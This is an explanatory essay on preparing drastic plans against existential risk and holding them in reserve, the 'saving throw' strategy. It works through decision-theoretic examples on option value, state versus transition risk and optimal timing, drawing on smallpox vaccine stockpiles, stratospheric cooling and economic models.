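# Preparing drastic plans against existential risk without carrying them out: the "saving throw" strategy, its merits and its dangers

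## What it means to prepare a drastic plan and hold it back

A saving throw against existential risk is a drastic plan that people prepare in advance and carry out only if the threat becomes worse than the plan itself. An existential risk is, roughly, a chance that humanity dies out or irreversibly loses its future in some other way. The plan is drastic because it could itself do grave harm, at worst a catastrophe on the same scale as the threat. Carrying it out would be reckless while the threat stays at its present level. But the threat may grow, and preparation can take years, so there is a case for doing the slow work early without carrying out the plan.

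Suppose, for example, that a disease which once killed a large share of the people it infected has disappeared, though samples of it may survive somewhere. A vaccine exists, but it kills a few of those who take it. Vaccinating the whole country now would kill healthy people to protect them from a disease that nobody has. But if the country threw the vaccine away and the disease came back, an epidemic might spread before anyone could make more. So the health ministry stockpiles the vaccine and releases it only if cases appear, when the vaccine is as dangerous as before but the disease has become a greater threat.

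The vaccine example understates how much harm a drastic plan could do. A country survives the deaths that a vaccine causes, but some of the plans proposed against existential risks could harm the whole world if they failed.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), described what it covers in an interview with Andy Fitch. Extinction is the easiest case to grasp, but Ord also counts a ruined planet on which the survivors can never be more than foragers, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. In all three cases, humanity permanently loses most of what it could have become.

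Philosophers still argue over the exact definition. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to judge a catastrophe by how the future actually turns out or by humanity's prospects at the time, and whether the loss is one of expected value or of potential. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object more broadly to the dominant approach, which defines existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value instead of by extinction. They argue that this approach rests on utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share (longtermists give great moral weight to the far future).

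The choice of definition affects which drastic plans are worth preparing. Under Ord's wider definition, a plan to prevent extinction by placing the whole world under one government that nobody can remove would bring about one of the outcomes it should guard against, even though it may look worthwhile if only extinction counts. Alexey Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, lists a totalitarian world government among the conceivable ways to prevent such risks, but he does not advocate it. He suggests that it may belong with what he calls "bad plans", which are more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one. A plan of that sort is not worth having ready, however much the threat grows.

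Nobody can learn about existential catastrophes by trial and error. Ord told Fitch that a scientist might want a thousand trials to measure the probability of a one-in-a-hundred outcome. An existential catastrophe allows none, so any estimate of its probability is a judgement from indirect evidence. The plan has the same problem. A vaccine can go through clinical trials, but a measure that acts on the whole atmosphere can't be tested on another planet first. People who say that a threat has become "worse than the plan" are therefore comparing two judgements, both of which may be badly wrong.

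### Drastic plans and harmless backups

Most backups against catastrophe do little harm if used on a false alarm, so nobody needs a theory of when to hold them back. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg sort defences into three layers: preventing catastrophes, responding to them before they become global, and resilience, which lets humanity escape extinction even after a global catastrophe. Refuges and seed stores belong to the resilience layer. Turchin reports that he and a co-author worked out eight versions of a submarine refuge, which would cost from one million to a hundred billion dollars and take 5 to 30 years to prepare. Even with an expensive refuge, a government that sent people in on a false alarm would lose only some money and suffer some embarrassment, and it could let everyone out the following week.

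A rough way to tell a harmless backup from a drastic one is to ask what would happen if it were used and the threat turned out to be nothing. If the result would mostly be wasted money, the backup is harmless, and the only argument is about the budget. If people would die, or the world would change irreversibly, the plan is drastic, and the decision to use it needs its own justification. By this test, a vaccine with deadly side effects is mildly drastic. Some of the advanced technologies that Turchin expects would finally end most risks are also drastic. He concedes that these might pose risks themselves, and that some, such as an AI that governs the world, would allow no second attempt.

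The distinction between harmless backups and drastic plans is not always clear. A stock of dangerous material does no harm in storage unless somebody steals it or has an accident with it, and even a refuge might tempt a government to put less effort into prevention. These risks are secondary for harmless backups, but for drastic plans they can determine whether the plan should exist at all.

### Where the name comes from

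The phrase "saving throw" comes from tabletop role-playing games. In Dungeons & Dragons, when a fireball is about to hit a character, the player rolls a twenty-sided die, and a good enough roll lets the character escape or suffer less. Fandom's *The Saving Throw (PHB)*, a wiki page of rules from the game's second edition, describes the roll as a chance, "however slim", of surviving certain destruction.

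A drastic plan resembles a saving throw in that it comes late, once the danger has arrived, and may well fail. But a player who rolls and fails is no worse off than one who never rolled, whereas a drastic plan can kill people whom the threat would have spared. According to the Dungeons and Dragons Wiki's *Saving Throw (5e24)*, which covers the 2024 edition, a player normally makes a saving throw only when a rule requires it. Outside the game, somebody has to write that rule, and somebody else has to follow it under pressure. A government also needs years to prepare a drastic plan, while the character dives to the ground by instinct.

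### Now, later or never

Anyone who could prepare a drastic plan has three choices: carry it out now, prepare it and hold it, or never prepare it.

People who would act now can argue that warnings are unreliable. If a threat gives no sign until it is too late, a plan that waits for a sign is useless. In its first weeks, a catastrophe may also wreck the factories and governments that the plan depends on. Protection that starts earlier also lasts longer, which Turchin counts in favour of simple measures available today. In the vaccine case, if the disease could return unnoticed and spread faster than clinics could respond, the ministry might do better to vaccinate everyone now and accept the deaths.

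Holding the plan back keeps the choice open until people know more, a benefit economists call option value. If the threat fades, the plan's harms are avoided. Turchin makes this a general rule. He proposes preparing every line of defence at the same time but carrying them out one by one, starting with the measure closest to the root of the problem. For global warming, his order is cutting emissions, then removing carbon from the air, and, only in an emergency, dimming sunlight with aerosols. This order leaves time to try the second measure if the first fails. It also leaves the least time to get the most drastic measure ready, so that preparation has to start early.

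The case against preparing any drastic plan is that once it exists, someone could steal it, a frightened government could order it carried out, or people could cite it as a reason to neglect ordinary prevention. Ord raised a related worry with Fitch, that institutions that take to heart the idea that they must never fail, even once, may overreach and diminish humanity's potential by the way they protect it. A government that thinks this way is more dangerous if it has a drastic plan ready.

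Which of these arguments should prevail depends on the threat, how much warning it gives, and how dangerous the plan is to keep. The case for holding the plan back relies on the warning arriving in time, the people in charge reading it correctly, and the plan staying safe in storage. The cases for acting now and for never making the plan don't rely on any of these conditions.

### The great downside dilemma

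Saving throws belong to a wider family of gambles. Seth Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, defines the great downside dilemma as any circumstance in which civilization must choose whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it worked out, but could end civilization if it did not. He starts with Russian roulette, which most people would refuse to play for a million dollars. Someone broke and ill, who has few years left and could buy treatment with the money, might reasonably accept. The gun is just as dangerous for that person, but declining to play is worse. The health ministry reasons the same way when it opens its warehouse.

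Baum finds two occasions when people have already faced the dilemma. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought the chance exceptionally small and went ahead. Their report on the question, dated 1946, still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The other occasion was in 1974, when astronomers sent a radio message from the Arecibo observatory towards a star cluster 25,000 light years away. Nobody knew then, or knows now, whether contact with another civilization would help humanity or destroy it. A reply could not arrive for almost 50,000 years.

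The physicists had more to lose by waiting than the astronomers did. They were working during a war, and their superiors believed that the bomb would spare them a bloody invasion. The astronomers had no deadline. They could have put off the message for a century and lost almost nothing, which is a good reason to hold back a gamble even if its risk is tiny.

Unlike a saving throw, many of the gambles in Baum's family aim purely at gain. Baum imagines an artificial general intelligence, a machine able to reason across a wide range of domains, that has a 50% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise double the human population, with people living as well as before. To judge that bet, one must first decide what a larger population is worth. He then imagines a machine with the same 50% chance of killing everyone, in a world where humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else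 if nobody launches it. This second bet has the form of a saving throw. Launching the machine and not launching it both risk human extinction, so one can begin by comparing the probabilities.

Comparing probabilities alone is misleading when one possible loss is much worse than the other, as is often the case. Baum writes that civilization could quite plausibly endure the worst of ordinary global warming, yet collapse if a program to cool the planet with particles in the stratosphere stopped abruptly. In that case, he argues, it may be best not to start the program, however painful the warming and however unlikely the abrupt stop. This argument is hard to accept without some limit, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of collapse would outweigh any amount of near-certain suffering. But he is right that a threat can be terrible and very likely and still not justify a plan that risks something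 worse. In 2014, he advised doing the research at once and leaving the decision for later, because warming was not yet bad enough to warrant the risk. He wants decision-makers to understand the risks by then and to have procedures that keep people from taking the bad ones.

### State risk and transition risk

The bet at 50% against 60% leaves out time. The machine's risk arrives all at once, on the day of the launch, while the 60% might build up over centuries. A risk that builds up like this is a state risk, which comes from being in a vulnerable situation and grows for as long as the situation lasts. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving from one situation to another. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), though some mentions are older. Bostrom used the term "step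 risk", and Ord used "transition risk" in *The Precipice*.

Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. If nobody deflects them, a large impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. If the chance of disaster is *r* in each year and stays constant, the chance of at least one disaster in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*. Baum cites an analysis that put the chance of nuclear war at between 0.1% and 1% a year, which comes to between about 10% and about 63% over a century.

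A transition risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so, according to the EA Forum entry, there is no presumption for or against postponing the transition. Delay helps if people use the time to make the transition safer, or if they discover that it is unnecessary.

Carrying out the plan now means taking its full transition risk to end the state risk, or at least shrink it. Without any plan, the state risk continues. Holding the plan as a saving throw means living with the state risk for now, adding any danger from keeping the plan ready, and taking the transition risk only if the warning comes. If a threat to humanity's survival ran at 0.1% a year, a plan with a one-off 5% chance of catastrophe would carry as much risk as about fifty years of waiting, but only about five years if the threat ran at 1% a year.

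Estimates of the two risks can shape policy even when nobody has a drastic plan in mind. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. This was largely why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable. Someone who rated the dangers of waiting higher would be more inclined to favor fast progress.

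Some plans do not fit neatly under either term. Particles in the stratosphere drop out within about five to ten years, so anyone who uses them to cool the planet has to keep replacing them. The transition leads into a new state with its own risk, and the total risk of the plan includes the chance that a war or a pandemic could interrupt the work in any later year.

Waiting must also bring some benefit. If the threat will neither change nor become clearer, and the plan will not get safer, each year of waiting only adds state risk, and the choice is whether to carry out the plan now or never.

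## When holding a dangerous plan in reserve lowers total risk

In the simplest case, people holding a plan in reserve will learn for certain whether the threat is high or low, in time to act on it. Real warnings are never that good, but this case sets an upper limit on how much better holding the plan in reserve could be than carrying it out now or never preparing it.

### A threat that turns out high or low

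Suppose the threat will turn out high with probability *q* and low with probability 1 − *q*. If nobody acts, the chance of catastrophe is *H* in the high case and *L* in the low case. Carrying out the plan eliminates the threat but causes a catastrophe of its own with probability *d*. Assume that *d* lies between *L* and *H*, so the plan is more dangerous than the low threat and less dangerous than the high one. Assume for now that both catastrophes would be equally bad.

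As an invented example, take *q* = 20%, *H* = 50%, *L* = 1% and *d* = 10%.

| Policy | Total risk of catastrophe | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | *qH* + (1 − *q*)*L* | 10.8% |
| Act now | *d* | 10% |
| Act only if the threat is high | *qd* + (1 − *q*)*L* | 2.8% |

If nobody ever carries out the plan, the high case adds 10 percentage points to total risk (20% of 50%) and the low case adds 0.8 points (80% of 1%). If people carry out the plan only in the high case, its 10% risk replaces the threat's 50%, so the high case adds 2 points instead of 10. The low case still adds 0.8 points.

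Holding the plan in reserve lowers total risk because there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone will carry it out, and in that case the alternative is much worse. The plan itself is no safer for being held back.

### Where the gain comes from

Holding the plan in reserve differs from never acting only if the threat is high, and it lowers total risk by *q*(*H* − *d*), or 8 points in the example. It differs from acting now only if the threat is low, and it lowers total risk by (1 − *q*)(*d* − *L*), or 7.2 points, because people avoid a dangerous plan they did not need. The gain over the better of the two fixed choices is the smaller of these amounts, 7.2 points.

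Decision analysts call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, defines it as the expected result of picking the best option in every state, minus the best expected result of any single option. In the example, that is 10% minus 2.8%, or 7.2 percentage points. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Unit 9*, a lecture series on the value of information, presents perfect information as a hypothetical that gives an upper bound on the value of real information. The real benefit is therefore at most 7.2 points, minus the harm from waiting, from mistaken warnings and from the danger of keeping the plan.

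Holding a plan in reserve has no benefit if *d* lies outside the range from *L* to *H*. Nobody should use a plan with a 60% chance of catastrophe against a threat whose own chance is at most 50%, so holding it is no better than never having it. A plan with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe is safer than even the low threat, so people should carry it out at once. In both cases, learning the level of the threat would not change the right choice. *Beyond expected values* (2023), a paper on environmental decisions, notes that data may look "worthless" in retrospect if they don't change the decision.

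The gain also shrinks if people are already nearly sure which case they are in. With the other figures fixed, the gain is largest when *q* is about 18.4%, where acting now and never acting carry the same risk. At *q* = 1% it is only 0.4 points.

These results rest on I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free evidence cannot lower a rational person's expected utility, since one can always ignore it. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), this guarantee can fail if a person's acts change how likely each state of the world is, if other people respond to the search for information, or if the person's beliefs are too vague to give exact probabilities. All three problems may arise with a drastic plan, because preparing one could make governments less careful about the threat or alarm a rival, and beliefs about existential risks are very vague.

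### Smallpox vaccine before and after an attack

Like the hypothetical health ministry that stockpiles a vaccine, the US government started building a stock of about 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine in the early 2000s in case terrorists released the virus. Meltzer (2003), in *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination*, compared the dangers of the vaccine and the disease for a person deciding whether to get vaccinated.

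Meltzer put the chance of a serious reaction to the smallpox vaccine at 1 in 100,000. If an attack has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and would infect 1,000 people in a population of 280 million before anyone noticed, a given person's chance of being among them is about 1 in 2.8 million. A serious reaction to the vaccine is then about 28 times as likely as infection without it. But after definite contact with a smallpox patient, Meltzer found that a person should refuse the vaccine only if three conditions all held: the vaccine was less than 1% effective, the chance of catching the disease was below 1%, and the risk of a serious reaction was above 1 in 5,000.

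A few people were better off being vaccinated before any attack. A member of a team sent to investigate suspected outbreaks might have a 40% chance of contact with the virus if an attack came. Meltzer calculated that this person should accept the vaccine in advance if the chance of an attack was above about 1 in 16,000. A government could therefore vaccinate the investigators and hold the remaining doses for everyone else. His model leaves out the protection that one person's vaccination gives to others, so it isn't enough to decide what a whole country should do.

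Meltzer also tested the assumption that both harms are equally bad. When he counted one case of smallpox as equal to 35 serious reactions, roughly the ratio of their death rates, an ordinary person would still decline the vaccine unless the chance of an attack approached 1 in 10.

The same adjustment works for catastrophes. If a catastrophe caused by the plan would be *w* times as bad as one caused by the threat, *wd* replaces *d* in the comparison. In the running example, holding the plan stops being worthwhile at *w* = 5, because the plan's weighted danger then equals the high threat's 50%. If the plan's failure would be less than a tenth as bad as the threat, people should carry out the plan now. Baum in effect gives *w* a very large value when he argues that civilization might do better to endure severe warming than to risk a collapse from an interrupted cooling program.

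### Plans that work only in part or grow more dangerous

Few drastic plans would remove a threat completely. Suppose the plan removes only 80% of it, reducing the risk in the high case from 50% to 10%. People who act in that case face the plan's own 10% risk and, if they survive that, the remaining 10% threat. Their total risk is 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%, which is still much lower than 50%.

Over both cases, the risk of acting now rises to 11.9%, while the risk of never acting stays at 10.8%. Acting only in the high case gives a risk of 4.6%. Acting now becomes the worst choice because people take on the plan's full risk and still face part of the threat. It beats never acting only if the plan removes more than about 92% of the threat, whereas a plan held for the high case needs to remove only about 11% of the threat in that case.

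Some plans may work less well if people wait to use them. *Flawed Emergency Intervention* (Pflüger, Wieners and colleagues, 2024) compares early and late cooling with stratospheric particles, using a climate model under very high emissions. In one simulation the cooling began in 2020 and held warming at 1.5°C, while in another it began in 2080 and brought a much hotter planet back to that level.

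The late intervention quickly cooled the surface, but the deep ocean kept its heat, which contributes to sea-level rise. It only partly stabilized the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northward. Dense surface water had already stopped sinking in the North Atlantic, and by 2100 the sinking had recovered only for a single year in one region. The early intervention limited all of these changes much better. Pflüger and colleagues chose extreme scenarios to show the physical limits, so their results are not forecasts. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a plan held until an emergency will work as well as it would have earlier.

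In the running example, even if the plan would remove the whole threat today, holding it in reserve would still be better than acting now as long as it removed more than 20% of the threat in a crisis.

A crisis may also make the plan more dangerous to carry out. Staff may be missing, supply lines may fail, and there may be no time to check the work. If the plan's own risk in the high case rises to *d*′, conditional deployment gives a total risk of *qd*′ + (1 − *q*)*L*. This is lower than the 10% risk of acting now until *d*′ reaches 46%, where the total is 9.2 + 0.8 = 10%. The threshold is high because in four cases out of five the threat turns out low and nobody uses the plan.

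If *d*′ is between 46% and 50%, acting early would have been the better policy, but people who have held the plan until the crisis should still use it, because the risk from the threat is 50%. If *d*′ is above 50%, they should not use it.

| Assumption | Never act | Act now | Act only if high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10.8% | 10.0% | 2.8% |
| Plan removes 80% of the threat | 10.8% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
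| Plan's own risk rises to 30% in a crisis | 10.8% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| Both problems together | 10.8% | 11.9% | 8.2% |

With both problems together, the advantage over never acting is only 2.6 points. If keeping the plan ready added that much risk, there would be no advantage to having it.

### What if the probabilities are guesses?

A critic can accept the arithmetic but reject the inputs, because for an existential threat *q*, *H* and *d* are guesses, and putting them into a formula makes them look more reliable than they are. Suppose the plan carries a 10% risk and the true threat is 8%. An official who sincerely estimates the threat at 12% will recommend carrying out the plan. That four-point error, far too small for anyone to detect, would lead a government to do something more dangerous than doing nothing.

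Plenty of evidence indicates that such estimates are unreliable. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Even agreement would be weak evidence that an estimate is right. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their answers clustered around 10%, but he thinks they probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts.

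Argument does not seem to bring people's estimates of existential risk closer together. In a 2022 tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organizers paid for persuasive arguments. A reader pointed out in the comments on the announcement that members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages.

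We also can't decide whose risk estimates to trust simply by comparing forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about long-term risks.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains a further weakness of very small estimates. When a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is *P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|¬*A*)*P*(¬*A*), where *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The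 total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. The same correction would barely change an estimate of 10%.

Serious scientists do make such mistakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Ord and colleagues also describe a particle collider at Brookhaven that ran for five years on a safety argument with an important flaw. The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that nobody would have been around to observe its destruction.

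This correction matters most for plans that their designers call very safe. Suppose that engineers estimate a plan's risk at 0.1%, well below a low threat of 1%, and conclude that everyone should use it now. If there is a 10% chance that their argument is flawed, and the risk would be 20% in that case, the plan's overall risk is about 2.1%. That is higher than the 1% threat, so people should hold the plan in reserve. The same correction applies to very low estimates of the threat.

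### Conclusions that survive bad estimates

If *d* lies between *L* and *H*, acting only in the high case beats both fixed choices for every value of *q* except 0 and 1. People who disagree about how likely the threat is to become high can therefore agree that holding the plan is better in principle, but they will disagree about how much better. The gain is 7.2 points at *q* = 20% but only 0.9 points at *q* = 90%, and a gain that small may not outweigh the risks of keeping the plan.

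The choice between acting now and never acting is much more sensitive to the estimates. In the example, acting now is slightly better, but never acting becomes better if *q* falls from 20% to 18%, or if *d* rises from 10% to 11%. So small a difference doesn't justify carrying out a drastic plan.

One way to test a conclusion is to give each number a range instead of a single value. Iskandar recommends separating the conclusions that hold under every probability compatible with the evidence from those that depend on one particular choice. Let *q* run from 5% to 50%, *H* from 30% to 80%, *L* from 0.1% to 3% and *d* from 5% to 25%. Holding the plan is the better choice throughout these ranges, but its advantage varies from a quarter of a percentage point to about 17 percentage points.

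A cautious person might instead judge each policy by its worst result within the ranges. The worst-case risk is 41.5% for never acting, 25% for acting now, and 14% for holding the plan. Iskandar notes that this rule suits people who want protection against unsupported optimism, though it can be too conservative if the ranges are very wide.

The ranges above favour holding the plan in reserve because the highest value of *d* is below the lowest value of *H*. If the ranges overlap, a calculation of this kind cannot establish that the plan is worth using, even in the high case, and the critic is right about such plans. With a plan at 10% and a threat at 12%, for example, modest errors in the estimates could reverse the conclusion.

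A plan with a 10% risk leaves more room for error when the threat is 50%. If the plan were twice as dangerous as estimated and the threat half as great, the plan would still be the better choice, at 20% against 25%. But this margin is too small for a disagreement as wide as the one in the tournament, where the experts' median estimate for extinction was six times the superforecasters'. If the threat were a sixth as great, it would be 8.3%, which is less than the plan's 10%.

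Preparing a plan requires weaker evidence than carrying it out, because people can still correct the estimate before they act. If the high threat turns out to be only 8%, they can leave the plan unused, and they will have lost only the resources spent preparing it and run whatever risk came with keeping it. If they carry it out by mistake, the harm may be permanent. In the worst case, where the plan is certain to cause a catastrophe, using it whenever the threat is high would raise the total risk from 10.8% to 20.8%. People can therefore reasonably require the threat to be much more dangerous than the plan before anyone uses it. This rule will sometimes leave a useful plan unused, but mostly when the threat is only slightly worse than the plan, so acting would gain little.

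## How long to wait for a better comparison of the risks

In the running example, people learn whether the threat is high or low without spending any time or resources. Real decision-makers may have to wait for years. In that time, research can make the plan safer and the threat easier to judge, but the catastrophe can also happen. At some point, another year of waiting increases the state risk by more than it reduces the risk of the plan.

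### When another year is no longer worth it

Let λ be the hazard, the chance per year that the threat causes a catastrophe before anyone carries out the plan. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that the plan succeeds if carried out after *t* years, so its own risk is *d*(*t*) = 1 − *p*(*t*). Assume that success ends the threat for good, failure is a catastrophe, and people care only about whether they end up safe, not when.

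If λ is constant, the chance of lasting *t* years without the plan is e^(−λ*t*). The chance of lasting that long and then carrying out the plan successfully is

*P*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) × *p*(*t*).

Waiting slightly longer changes this chance at the rate

*P*′(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) × [*p*′(*t*) − λ*p*(*t*)].

Waiting a year improves the plan's chance of success by *p*′. It also brings a chance λ*p* that the threat strikes during the year and prevents a success that people could have had. They should wait while *p*′ is larger than λ*p* and act when the two are equal, that is, when *p*′/*p* = λ.

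To get a number out of this rule, one has to assume how quickly the plan improves. Suppose its risk falls at a steady rate β, so that *d*(*t*) = *d*₀e^(−β*t*). Then *p*′ is β*d*, the condition becomes β*d* = λ(1 − *d*), and people should act once the plan's risk is down to

*d* = λ/(λ + β).

With β at 10% a year, the threshold is about 1% for a hazard of 0.1% a year and about 9% for a hazard of 1% a year. The plan's starting risk *d*₀ affects only the time it takes to reach the threshold, not the threshold itself.

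If research is slower, it is right to accept a more dangerous plan, because each year of waiting achieves less. If β were 2% instead of 10%, the threshold at a hazard of 0.1% would rise from 1% to almost 5%.

Safety work need not follow this curve. The essay *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the best date for building a superintelligent AI that could then protect humanity from other dangers. It assumes that the risk from the AI itself starts at 50% and falls in a straight line, by one percentage point a year. Delay then lowers total risk as long as each year of it adds less than about one point of other risk. Natural dangers such as asteroids add far less, about 0.0001 points a year in total, based on Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century.

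If the plan's risk fell in a straight line to zero over fifty years, and the hazard were below 1% a year, people would wait the full fifty years. I doubt the last percentage point of risk will be as easy to remove as the first, and if the work slows down near the end, the right date to carry out the plan comes earlier.

### A threat that grows while people wait

Suppose the plan's own risk starts at 20%, the hazard is 0.1% a year, and β is 10%. Carrying out the plan at once would be a bad choice, since it is as risky as living with the threat for more than two centuries. After ten years of research the plan's risk is 7.4%, still well above the 1% threshold. Waiting another year would lower that risk by about 0.7 points and add about 0.1 points of risk from the threat, so people still wait. If nothing changes, they will act after about thirty years, and their total risk, counted from the start,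 will be 3.9%.

Now suppose that in year ten the hazard jumps to 1% a year and stays there. The threshold rises to about 9%, and the plan's risk, at 7.4%, is already below it. Waiting another year would still take 0.7 points off the plan's risk, but the hazard would now add about 0.9 points, so people should act at once. If they waited until the old date, twenty years later, they would face a total risk of 19% instead of 7.4%.

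Acting at once is better only if the higher hazard would last more than about five years. If it fell back to 0.1% after a single bad year, people would do better to wait out the year and keep to the old date, with a total risk of about 3.8%. Somebody therefore has to judge how long the danger will last as well as how large it is, and the duration may be harder to judge in the middle of a crisis.

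As the plan gets safer, a smaller rise in the threat is enough to justify using it:

| Years of research | Plan's own risk | Lasting hazard that justifies acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.5% a year |
| 10 | 7.4% | 0.8% a year |
| 20 | 2.7% | 0.3% a year |
| 30 | 1.0% | 0.1% a year |

These figures are for humanity as a whole. A government that also fears for its own survival will use a higher λ and accept a more dangerous plan.

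The model also implies something that many people will reject. If the hazard never falls, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, so people should eventually carry out even a terrible plan. If the plan's risk were stuck at 50%, they should carry it out today, although a hazard of 0.1% a year would take almost 700 years to add up to the same risk. This follows from counting only the final outcome, which gives no value to the centuries that people would live through in the meantime, and from assuming that nobody will ever find another way to reduce the hazard.

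### The value of keeping the choice open

Besides waiting for the plan to get safer, people may wait because they will know more later. Economists worked out the value of waiting to learn more in the 1970s, while studying whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as if they were known. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Both papers led to the idea of option value.

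Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Land that people develop in the first period stays developed. If they leave it alone, they can still develop it in the second period, once they have learned what each use is worth. The option value is what that news is worth to people who have kept both uses open, and it has the same form as the expected value of perfect information:

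E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Like the value of Good's free evidence, it is never negative, and the result does not depend on any dislike of risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, uses a forest as an example. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something precious and 60 if it turns out to be ordinary. Clearing it in the second period is worth 140 either way. A government that waits to find out can get 320 in the first case and 140 in the other. A government that has promised to keep the forest forever gets only 60 if it is ordinary, and one that has already cleared it can never get the 320.

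In the running example, perfect information was worth 7.2 points, which is an option value in this sense. Acting now looked slightly better than never acting, but people who act now give up the chance to find out that the threat is low. A narrow advantage over never acting is therefore not enough to justify acting now, because the plan also has to be better than waiting.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached the same result for business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can build a factory this year or next, without knowing whether the price of its product will rise or fall, holds something like a financial option, which it uses up by building. Fisher proves that the two theories are formally equivalent. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the corresponding rule that a firm should stop waiting and invest only when the cost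 of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

A firm may lose much of the value of waiting if a competitor can build first. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, observes that standard option theory predicts delay when a technology is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that AI could lead to a global catastrophe. Tan models this as a race in which each side tries to pre-empt the other. An option value calculated for a single careful decision-maker is too high for a plan that several rivals could carry out.

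### Waiting can be irreversible too

A catastrophe that happens during the wait is just as permanent as the harm from acting too soon, which early writing on option value concentrated on. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) distinguishes two kinds of irreversibility. Money spent on an environmental policy cannot be recovered, which favours waiting, but pollution in the meantime may do permanent damage, which favours acting now.

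His numerical example shows how easily waiting can become the better choice. A policy that costs $2 billion would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that figure will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal probability, and stay there. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives adopting the policy today a net benefit of $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years and adopting the policy only if the damage rises to $30 is worth $87 million more.

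In that version, 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally every year. Lowering this to 1%, which makes the damage harder to reverse, changes Pindyck's result, and acting now becomes better than waiting by $162 million. The advice therefore depends on a figure that scientists might well dispute.

He then widens the uncertainty without changing the average, so that the damage will turn out to be either zero or $40. With the 2% decay rate, this raises the advantage of waiting from $87 million to $506 million, even though the worst outcome is now worse. If the damage proves high, society will adopt the policy in either case. Waiting saves the $2 billion that society would regret having spent if the damage proved to be zero. Similarly, in the running example, the gain from waiting over acting now was (1 − *q*)(*d* − *L*), which does not depend on the high threat *H*.

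That formula holds only if people are still around to use the plan when the news comes. Pollution builds up gradually, and a society that has waited ten years too long can still adopt the policy, at a higher price. But an existential catastrophe during the wait would kill the people who were going to decide. The irreversibility of the plan is therefore not enough to justify waiting, and one also has to know how likely the catastrophe is to happen before the news arrives.

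### Four conditions for waiting

Waiting for better information makes sense if it could change the decision, if it would arrive before the plan stops working, if the risk during the wait is smaller than the expected gain from waiting, and if the plan stays usable.

There is no reason to wait for information that could not change the decision. In the case where the plan's risk has fallen to 7.4%, acting at once is right only if the lasting hazard exceeds about 0.8% a year, so a study that could at most raise the estimate of that hazard from 0.1% to 0.3% would make no difference. People might still wait for the plan to become safer, but then they should spend the money on improving the plan instead of on the study.

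The news must also come in time. In the running example, suppose that when the threat is high, people learn of it in time with probability *s* and otherwise face the full 50% risk. Their total risk is then 10.8% minus 8*s* percentage points, or 6.8% if the news is in time half the time. Waiting is better than acting now unless *s* is below 10%. This threshold is low because acting now is hardly better than doing nothing in this example. With a safer plan, the warning has to be more reliable to justify waiting. If the plan's own risk were 5% instead of 10%, *s* would have to be above about 64%.

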